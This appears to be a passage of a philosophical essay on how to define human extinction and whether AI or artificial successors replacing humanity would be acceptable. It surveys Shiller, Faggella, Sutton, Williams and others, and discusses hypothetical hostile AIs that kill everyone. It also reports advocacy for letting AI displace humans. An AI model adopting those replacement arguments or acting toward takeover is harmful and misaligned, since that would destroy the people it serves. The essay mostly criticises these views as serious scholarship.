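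A hostile AI is a harder case for the wide definitions. If it counts as intelligent life that began on Earth, it is "humanity" in Bostrom's sense even after it has killed all of us. Torres concludes that this would be more like genocide than the killing of everyone, although eight billion people would have died. Bostrom could still call it an existential catastrophe, because his definition of existential risk also includes the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for a desirable future. But he could not call it human extinction without changing his definition of humanity.

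Ord's condition does not clearly exclude the AI either. A moral agent is a being that can act on moral reasons, even if, like a human murderer, it sometimes fails to. An AI that understood the case against killing us and killed us anyway might therefore qualify. On Greaves's definition, the AI would have to be sentient, and there is no accepted test for sentience.

Torres discusses an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which kills people for the useful atoms in their bodies. The extinction would be terminal, because *Homo sapiens* would be gone for ever, but not final, because Torres counts anything that comes after us as a successor, including the AI. Torres also calls it normative extinction, because a future spent making paperclips would lack almost everything we might want from a successor.

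The phrase "Earth-originating" in Bostrom's 2013 definition is too broad because it covers species that evolve after us. A civilisation built by the descendants of crows would satisfy the definition, although Bostrom had earlier excluded such a species from humanity's future. If a new technological species takes a billion years to evolve on average, it has a 22% chance of appearing within 250 million years. On Bostrom's wording, if extinction has to be permanent, humanity would therefore have at least a 22% chance of surviving a virus that killed every human.

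Two unrelated humanities could even exist at once. If people moved to another star while Earth was still habitable, and an intelligent species later evolved here, both would be Earth-originating intelligent life, even if neither ever learned of the other.

Greaves and MacAskill also require descent, which excludes the crows but raises the question of what counts as a descendant. Biological descent leaves out uploads, which they want to be able to include. Roden's wide descent includes uploads, but also an AI that killed us. Ord's phrase "give rise to" has a similar problem. If monkeys carrying a human brain gene escaped from a laboratory and their descendants became intelligent ten million years later, we would have unintentionally helped to bring those descendants about, and it is unclear whether that counts as giving rise to them.

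Dropping the reference to Earth altogether would be worse. If a catastrophe had to destroy all value in the universe, nobody could tell whether our extinction was one without first finding out whether aliens existed and how well they lived. Greaves avoids this by asking how much value an event would destroy, regardless of how much would remain elsewhere.

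## Whether it matters that the survivors be human

Two people could agree about exactly what the survivors will be like, including whether they are conscious and what they inherited from us, and still disagree about whether to be glad. With a wide enough definition of "humanity", someone can say that it survives almost any outcome, but the definition is not a reason to welcome that outcome.

Émile Torres sorts views on human extinction by what would be bad about it. On an equivalence view, only the process can be bad, because it may cause suffering and cut lives short, so nothing bad would have happened if everybody freely stopped having children. On a further-loss view, the absence of people afterwards is also bad, since it rules out all future happiness, knowledge and art. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if there were no more people. One of them, David Benatar, argues that coming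 into existence always harms the person who does, but like most pro-extinctionists he rejects killing as a way to end the species.

Parfit gave the best-known argument that human extinction would be a loss beyond the deaths it involves. In *Reasons and Persons* he compared peace with a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought that losing the last 1% would be far worse than losing the first 99%, because Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation has barely begun. He did not insist that those who live in that future be *Homo sapiens*. Near the end of the last volume of *On What Matters* (2017), he wrote that it matters whether we have "descendants or successors" during the billions of years when that would be possible, and that it matters even more if we are the only rational beings in the universe.

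The table shows what each position implies for three futures. The hostile AI is one that feels nothing and leaves nothing of value behind.

| Position | Everyone freely stops having children | A hostile AI kills everyone | People willingly give way to happier, conscious beings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Not bad | Terrible, because of the deaths and suffering | Not bad |
| Further loss | Very bad | Terrible, and the lost future may be worse than the deaths | Depends on whether the newcomers supply what would be lost |
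| Pro-extinctionist, because life is bad | An improvement | A terrible way to reach a better state | Good that humans end, bad if the newcomers suffer |
| In favour of replacement | Very bad | Terrible | Good |

Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, also calls advocates of replacement pro-extinctionists. The label fits those who want *Homo sapiens* to end, but it obscures how much they differ from Benatar, since an empty universe would appal them.

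### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller makes a careful argument for replacement in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He assumes that engineers will be able to build minds that match ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, and that they could leave out our vices fairly easily. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. As a result, people age, want things they cannot have and treat one another cruelly, but artificial people need not do so.

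Shiller starts from a premise most people accept, that we should not enrich ourselves by doing far greater harm to future generations. Climate policy is the usual example. The people who suffer under a policy that heats the planet would not have existed under a different one, because different people would have met and had children. Most of us still think the policy is wrong. Shiller argues that anyone who thinks so should also accept his Future Beneficence Principle, which holds that if we can greatly improve the lives of future generations with comparatively little sacrifice, we should do it, even if that changes who those generations are.

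He finds no good reason to accept the duty not to harm but reject the duty to benefit. When our choices determine who will exist, nobody is worse off than they would otherwise have been. A duty not to lower welfare can then only mean a duty not to choose a worse future when a better one is available, which is the same as a duty to choose the better one.

The rest of the argument follows from limited resources. The land, energy and raw materials that support humans could instead support more artificial people, with better lives. Once that is possible, Shiller concludes, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race". He rules out force and suicide. People would have artificial offspring in place of biological ones, or each generation would be much smaller than the last, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. Shiller leaves open whether this is a strict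 duty, but calls it the "good and decent" thing to do. In a footnote, he finds it about as plausible that we should end all animal life on Earth for the same reason.

Shiller answers several objections by pointing to how much freedom the designers of artificial people would have. If hardship gives life depth, they could include the right amount, and it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had already done so. If medicine could perfect human beings, those humans would still need farmland. If variety is valuable, artificial people could vary more than we do, and a few small human communities could carry on to add variety. By allowing for these communities, Shiller no longer argues for complete human extinction, only for humans to become very few.

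### Testing the premises

Shiller accepts that it is "very reasonable" to doubt whether we could ever know that an artificial mind was conscious. The doubt matters more here than in most decisions, because nobody could reverse a mistake after the last human died. If our artificial successors were not conscious, the planet would be left to beings like Erler's sleepwalkers, who write great novels but feel nothing.

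Adding up expected welfare can make doubt about whether artificial people are conscious count for almost nothing. Suppose that the resources one person needs could support a thousand artificial people, each with a life as good as a human's if they are conscious. A 1% chance that they are conscious then gives ten expected good lives for every human life given up. Following this arithmetic would mean handing the Earth to beings that were 99% likely to feel nothing. Shiller does not argue this way, but his appeal to efficient use of resources invites the argument. The result is a good reason to distrust simple addition when the stakes are this uneven.

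The same kind of arithmetic shows that there is no hurry. If the newcomers could thrive on Earth for 250 million years, putting off the handover by 10,000 years would shorten that time by one part in 25,000. Waiting would be worth it if further research raised the chance that the newcomers were conscious from 50% to anything above 50.002%.

The claims of people now alive are the biggest problem for the argument, because Shiller's principle applies only when we would lose comparatively little. Many people want children and grandchildren, and want the places and customs they love to continue. Shiller compares attachment to our own species with bias in favour of one's own sex or race. Even if he is right, people who give up having children because of his argument lose something they wanted, and we have to count that loss.

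Voluntary extinction would also require almost universal consent. If 99.9% of people agreed to have no children, eight million would not. If those eight million and their descendants had four surviving children per couple, the population would return to eight billion after ten generations, or 250 years. Shiller allows that people may have a right to decide for themselves what kind of children to have. If that right is respected, humanity would die out only if practically everyone agreed in every generation.

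An AI that killed people to make room for better beings could not justify this by Shiller's argument alone. It would also need the claim that creating a new life can make up for ending another. Peter Singer accepted that claim for animals with no sense of themselves as existing over time, but denied it for persons. He defended the difference with a "debit" view of preferences, on which creating an unsatisfied desire is bad and satisfying it only cancels that badness, so a new person's happiness cannot make up for a death. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally “replaceable”?*, argues that the debit view is untenable. One difficulty is that it makes creating almost anyone bad, since nobody gets everything they want. Singer's conclusion about persons could still be defended on the simpler ground that someone who is killed loses their own future, which another person's happiness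 does not restore.

### The worthy successor

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, campaigns for AI developers to aim for a "Worthy Successor" to humanity. Torres quotes him defining this as a posthuman mind so able and so good that "you would gladly prefer" to have it, rather than humanity, govern and decide the future of life. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the subject at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended.

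Faggella told his guests that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries the flame, perhaps not the best one. He said people could tie their morality to "23 chromosomes" forever or ask "the cosmic questions". His guests did not all agree. Some hoped to merge with machines, and a biologist expected only a select group to make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company was content for no humans to survive, reasoning that the human spirit would live on because the models had learned from human writing.

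Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the training of machines by reward), is the movement's most distinguished scientist. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that succession to AI is inevitable, that the machines may "displace us from existence", and that "we should not resist" this. He has also said that we can choose whether to see such machines as offspring to be proud of or strangers to be horrified by.

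Lighting one torch from another does not put out the first, so Faggella's image gives people who value consciousness a reason to make conscious machines but no reason for humans to give way to them. To argue that they should, he needs Shiller's point about resources, which is strong on one crowded planet but weak in a galaxy of more than a hundred billion stars. Bentham's Bulldog's compromise, in which people keep the solar system and reflective AIs decide about the rest, would sacrifice very little potential consciousness. The company researcher's consolation is weaker still, since a machine can learn from human writing without caring about anything its writers cared about.

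Torres counts Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for warning that AI will probably kill everyone, among the movement's allies. Yudkowsky did say that he would sacrifice all of humanity to get superintelligent beings who cared about each other and enjoyed life, but only if this were the only way to get them and a reliable one. He does not believe that current AI research offers a reliable way. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, rejects the whole project. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he accuses Sutton and the Google co-founder Larry Page of "playing dice with humanity's future", and says the law should forbid AI systems that are designed to have their own self-interest and are able to overpower us.

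### Williams and the human prejudice

Bernard Williams would have rejected the idea that there are cosmic questions of the kind Faggella asks. His essay *The Human Prejudice*, published in 2006, three years after his death, begins by denying that the universe has a point of view. Williams thinks Bertrand Russell was muddled to be gloomy about how small and brief we are, because if the universe has no standard of importance, we can neither meet it nor fall short of it. The only point of view left is ours, and from it human beings matter more to us, which does not imply that they matter more absolutely.

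Critics call favouring humans a prejudice like racism. Williams answers that when racists had to justify themselves, they gave further reasons, such as claims about intelligence, that were false. People who favour humans rarely look for further reasons. When we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how rational they are. Philosophers like Singer would put self-awareness or rationality in place of being human. They then have to explain why those properties matter. If they answer that we value them, the same is true of being human.

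Williams then imagines aliens who are benevolent, fair-minded and far more experienced than we are at running peaceful societies. Knowing our history, they might conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until we are removed. Some humans would collaborate on principle, and others would resist with the slogan "Defend humanity". The resisters, Williams says, would be appealing to loyalty to their species, an ethical idea people already use every day without naming it. He ends by asking, "Which side are you on?" His aliens are close to what Faggella means by a worthy successor, although humans did not create them.

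The bioethicist Julian Savulescu published the most detailed reply in 2010, and *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) summarises it in order to answer it. Savulescu holds that we have reason to relieve pain because pain is bad, and that this requires no cosmic order. He thinks being human is only a matter of chromosomes or the ability to interbreed, and that neither has moral weight. On his view, we would hardly mind finding out that half the people we knew were made of silicon. He concludes that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line", though people attacked by aliens could still defend themselves out of self-interest.

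Singer says more bluntly that if a fair judge found that removing humanity was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should put aside our tribal instincts and side with what is right. He thinks it far-fetched that a judge would ever find this.

Grau replies that Savulescu has the wrong concept of a human being. People had the everyday idea of a fellow human long before anyone knew about chromosomes, and it would include the silicon neighbours. Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*, also defends Williams against Savulescu. Grau's reply is convincing, and it applies to people who are a separate species only because of ten chromosome exchanges. But if silicon neighbours count as human in the sense that matters, uploads might too, and so might robots who had grown up among us. This kind of loyalty is therefore no reason to draw the line at *Homo sapiens*.

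They also disagree about the impartial observer, an imaginary judge who takes account of everyone's suffering equally. Williams says that if we felt all the suffering in the world for even a moment, we would want to destroy the planet. Singer and Savulescu object that the observer would feel the happiness as well. Grau doubts that this would much comfort anyone who felt it all, and points to the character in *The Brothers Karamazov* who would refuse to build a happy world on the torture of one child. That is a good reason not to imagine the observer calmly adding up happiness and suffering, though someone can add up welfare without imagining an observer.

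The two sides ultimately disagree about whether anything can be good or bad even if nobody cares about it. If suffering is bad in itself, a world of happier successors can be better than ours no matter who prefers it. If Williams is right, nobody is in a position to make that comparison, and the resisters do nothing wrong by staying loyal to humanity. He does not show, however, that a future without humans would be worse.

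### Humanity's own value, and our need of people after us

Johann Frick argues that it would be worse if the survivors were not human, because humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, whatever use it is to anyone. He points to our capacities for complex language, rational thought, morality, art, science and a sense of history. The proper response to something of final value is to cherish and protect it, which doesn't require wanting more and more of it. Frick can therefore reject the idea that extinction is bad only because fewer happy people would live. That idea implies that trillions of people living all at once and then dying out would be just as good as the same number spread over millions of years.

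Finneron-Burns points out that humans die, so humanity is more like a forest than the Sphinx. Someone who values a forest need not plant other forests, but must keep replacing its trees. Frick's view works if the value lies in humanity as a whole, but he must then say how many people that requires. The harder question about replacement is whether the value belongs to our capacities or to us, since machines might have every capacity on Frick's list. If humanity has final value in the way an old building or a species of whale does, a better copy would not make up for losing the original. But Frick's list mostly describes what humans can do, which makes it easier for someone like Shiller to claim that artificial people would inherit the value along with the abilities.

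Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), asks readers to imagine that they will live out their normal lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In another version, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone becomes infertile. Neither scenario shortens the reader's own life, but Scheffler expects that most people would still lose heart. Someone might see no point in starting cancer research that would take fifty years, or in improving schools. He concludes that we depend more than most of us notice on the "collective afterlife", his name for the lives of other people after our own deaths.

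If he is right, that counts against Shiller's claim that the last humans could live in relative comfort. But the philosopher John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* (2017) that human-like beings we construct could also provide the afterlife, and that there are reasons to prefer them to biological children. Whether they would do as well as biological descendants depends on the project. Robots could finish a mathematical theory, but they would have no use for a cure for cancer. Scheffler adds in a later book that to value something is partly to want it to last, and he mentions singing, friendship, family celebrations and jokes. Some people who love these things might be content for machines to carry them on, but others would feel that the family had gone.

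Scheffler's argument also becomes weaker the more distant the end of humanity is. He discusses the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding, a worry everyone finds comic. Hardly anyone gives up a project because mammals may die out in 250 million years. Our projects depend on there being people over the next few centuries, and perhaps on some assurance that the end is far off.

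### Preferring our own descendants

Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, makes a simpler case on LessWrong. She grants that it would be hard to justify a theory of value on which only biological humans count, and she doesn't offer one. She prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family, and she would not sterilise her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She thinks people who favour succession are asking us to choose the end of humanity, not merely to accept it.

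Panickssery would accept very gradual change, provided each generation comes from the last and endorses the next. She compares human evolution from apes with a story in which apes raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, then peacefully sterilise the apes and take over. She could imagine accepting a faithful, much faster simulation of her family's future evolution, as long as everyone in it really lived. She is unsure about editing herself, gene by gene, into her own remote descendant.

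One reader answered that people also have an inborn wish to hurt their opponents, and rightly suppress it. This is a good objection to the claim that a preference is good because it is inborn, which Panickssery's wording sometimes suggests. But it does not undermine the preference for humans itself, which most people would still endorse on reflection, as they endorse loving their own children more than strangers. It is less clear what that preference can justify. Parents may favour their children with their own money, but they may not injure other people's children to do it. If there were conscious AIs with claims of their own, partiality would allow us to keep a home for humans but not to mistreat the AIs.

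Over a long enough time, a preference for one's own descendants becomes a wish for the human line to continue. Models of human ancestry suggest that everyone who lived more than about 15,000 years ago either has no descendants today or is an ancestor of everyone alive. If the population kept mixing, then long before Earth lost its mammals, anyone alive today who still had descendants would be an ancestor of every living human.

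Partiality probably does not reach so far directly. Our ancestors of 250 million years ago were cynodonts, small animals that were not yet quite mammals. Few people feel loyal to them, and nobody thinks their line went wrong by producing creatures so unlike them. People today can care about their grandchildren and about whatever those grandchildren will care about, which will include grandchildren of their own. Such a chain could run through ten million generations, but it gives people alive now only an indirect interest in its far end, and one indifferent generation would break it. Loyalty in Williams's sense needs a "we" that includes both sides, and beings 250 million years from now would probably not include us in theirs.

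### What surveys show

The public has been asked very little about this, and the existing surveys address it only indirectly. In 2021 Daily Nous announced a survey of philosophers by Torres and colleagues, with about 50 questions on human extinction, including some about our becoming a new species. Students and professors could take it by following a link, so it would reach people interested in the subject and could not show what philosophers in general think. Readers also complained about the wording. One pointed out that the statement "A world without humanity would, all things considered, be good" could mean that such a world would be good in itself or that it would be better than ours.

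The 2020 PhilPapers survey, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, used a more systematic sample of academic philosophers, and 1,785 took part. One question was whether someone whose brain is replaced by a digital emulation survives or dies. Of those who answered it, about 54% leaned towards death and 27% towards survival. Most of those who leaned towards death would presumably not think that we had lived on in a world of uploads, though the question was about one person's survival and not about whether such a world would be bad.

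The nearest evidence on public opinion comes from Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, who in 2019 put a version of Parfit's comparison to more than a thousand British people. They asked which was the greater loss, going from no catastrophe to one that kills 80% of humanity, or going from that to extinction. Only about a quarter of those who got the plain question chose the step to extinction, but about three quarters did among those told that the survivors would go on to build a future better than today in every way. These answers suggest that people judge extinction largely by how good the lost future would have been. They do not show that the same people would accept a good future without humans. Vox says the average person would find that idea repugnant, which is likely, but it cites no poll.

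### If the species will end anyway

The last argument for replacement is that *Homo sapiens* will not last anyway, so nothing is lost if its successors come soon. If our species lasts about as long as other mammal species, it will be gone in a few million years, and whatever is alive when Earth stops being habitable will not be human. This argument does not depend on machines being better than humans.

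In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton defended the inevitability of AI succession in four steps. He argued that no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, so nobody can stop the research; that researchers will work out how intelligence works; that they will not stop at the human level; and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain most of the resources and power. Each step is plausible, though the first is probably the weakest, since countries have sometimes agreed to leave a technology alone. But the conclusion is only that others will be more powerful than we are, which need not mean our extinction. Humans are much more powerful than chimpanzees, and chimpanzees still exist, though precariously. The further claim that we should not resist also needs a premise about value, such as Shiller's.

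The premise that the species will end anyway is also only a forecast, and it could be wrong if people kept correcting their children's genomes and avoided dying out.

Even if humanity's end is certain, that is no reason to hasten it, just as the certainty of death gives nobody a reason to die this year. The date matters because if eight billion people lived on Earth at any time for another million years, with each person living 80 years, there would be a hundred trillion more human lives. An advocate of replacement can answer that better lives would fill the same years, but that is the replacement argument again, which inevitability does not strengthen and which still needs all its premises about consciousness and addition.

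If only the final state mattered, it would make sense to skip the intermediate stages and install the final inhabitants now. But Panickssery says she values her children whether or not they have children of their own, and most parents would say the same. For someone who values every generation this way, each one that never lives is a loss.

Gradual evolution and deliberate replacement can therefore differ morally even if they produce equally unfamiliar beings. Nobody consents to gradual evolution, but it wrongs no one because nobody is doing it. People who chose to replace others would owe them a justification and a chance to refuse.

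A slow transition gives people a chance to refuse it. In Shiller's gentlest plan, each generation is smaller than the last. If every couple had one child, eight billion people would fall below ten thousand in about twenty generations, or 500 years. That is quick by biological standards, since a natural split into two species takes several hundred thousand years. But it would leave time to see what the artificial people were like, and to change course if they turned out cruel or the evidence that they were conscious proved unsound. A takeover within a few years would allow neither. Slowness has no value by itself, though, since a regime could also be slow in sterilising unwilling groups, one per century.

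Continuity matters to the people handing over the world. If they had raised artificial children, taught them and argued with them, they could reasonably feel that they were leaving the world to someone, as Moravec and Minsky hoped with their "mind-children". They would not have that comfort if a system that nobody had raised took control of the power stations, even if it were as happy as the children.

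Violent replacement fails on consent, pace and continuity. If a machine killed eight billion people this century, each would lose the rest of their life, and that loss would be no smaller because their species had only a few million years left.
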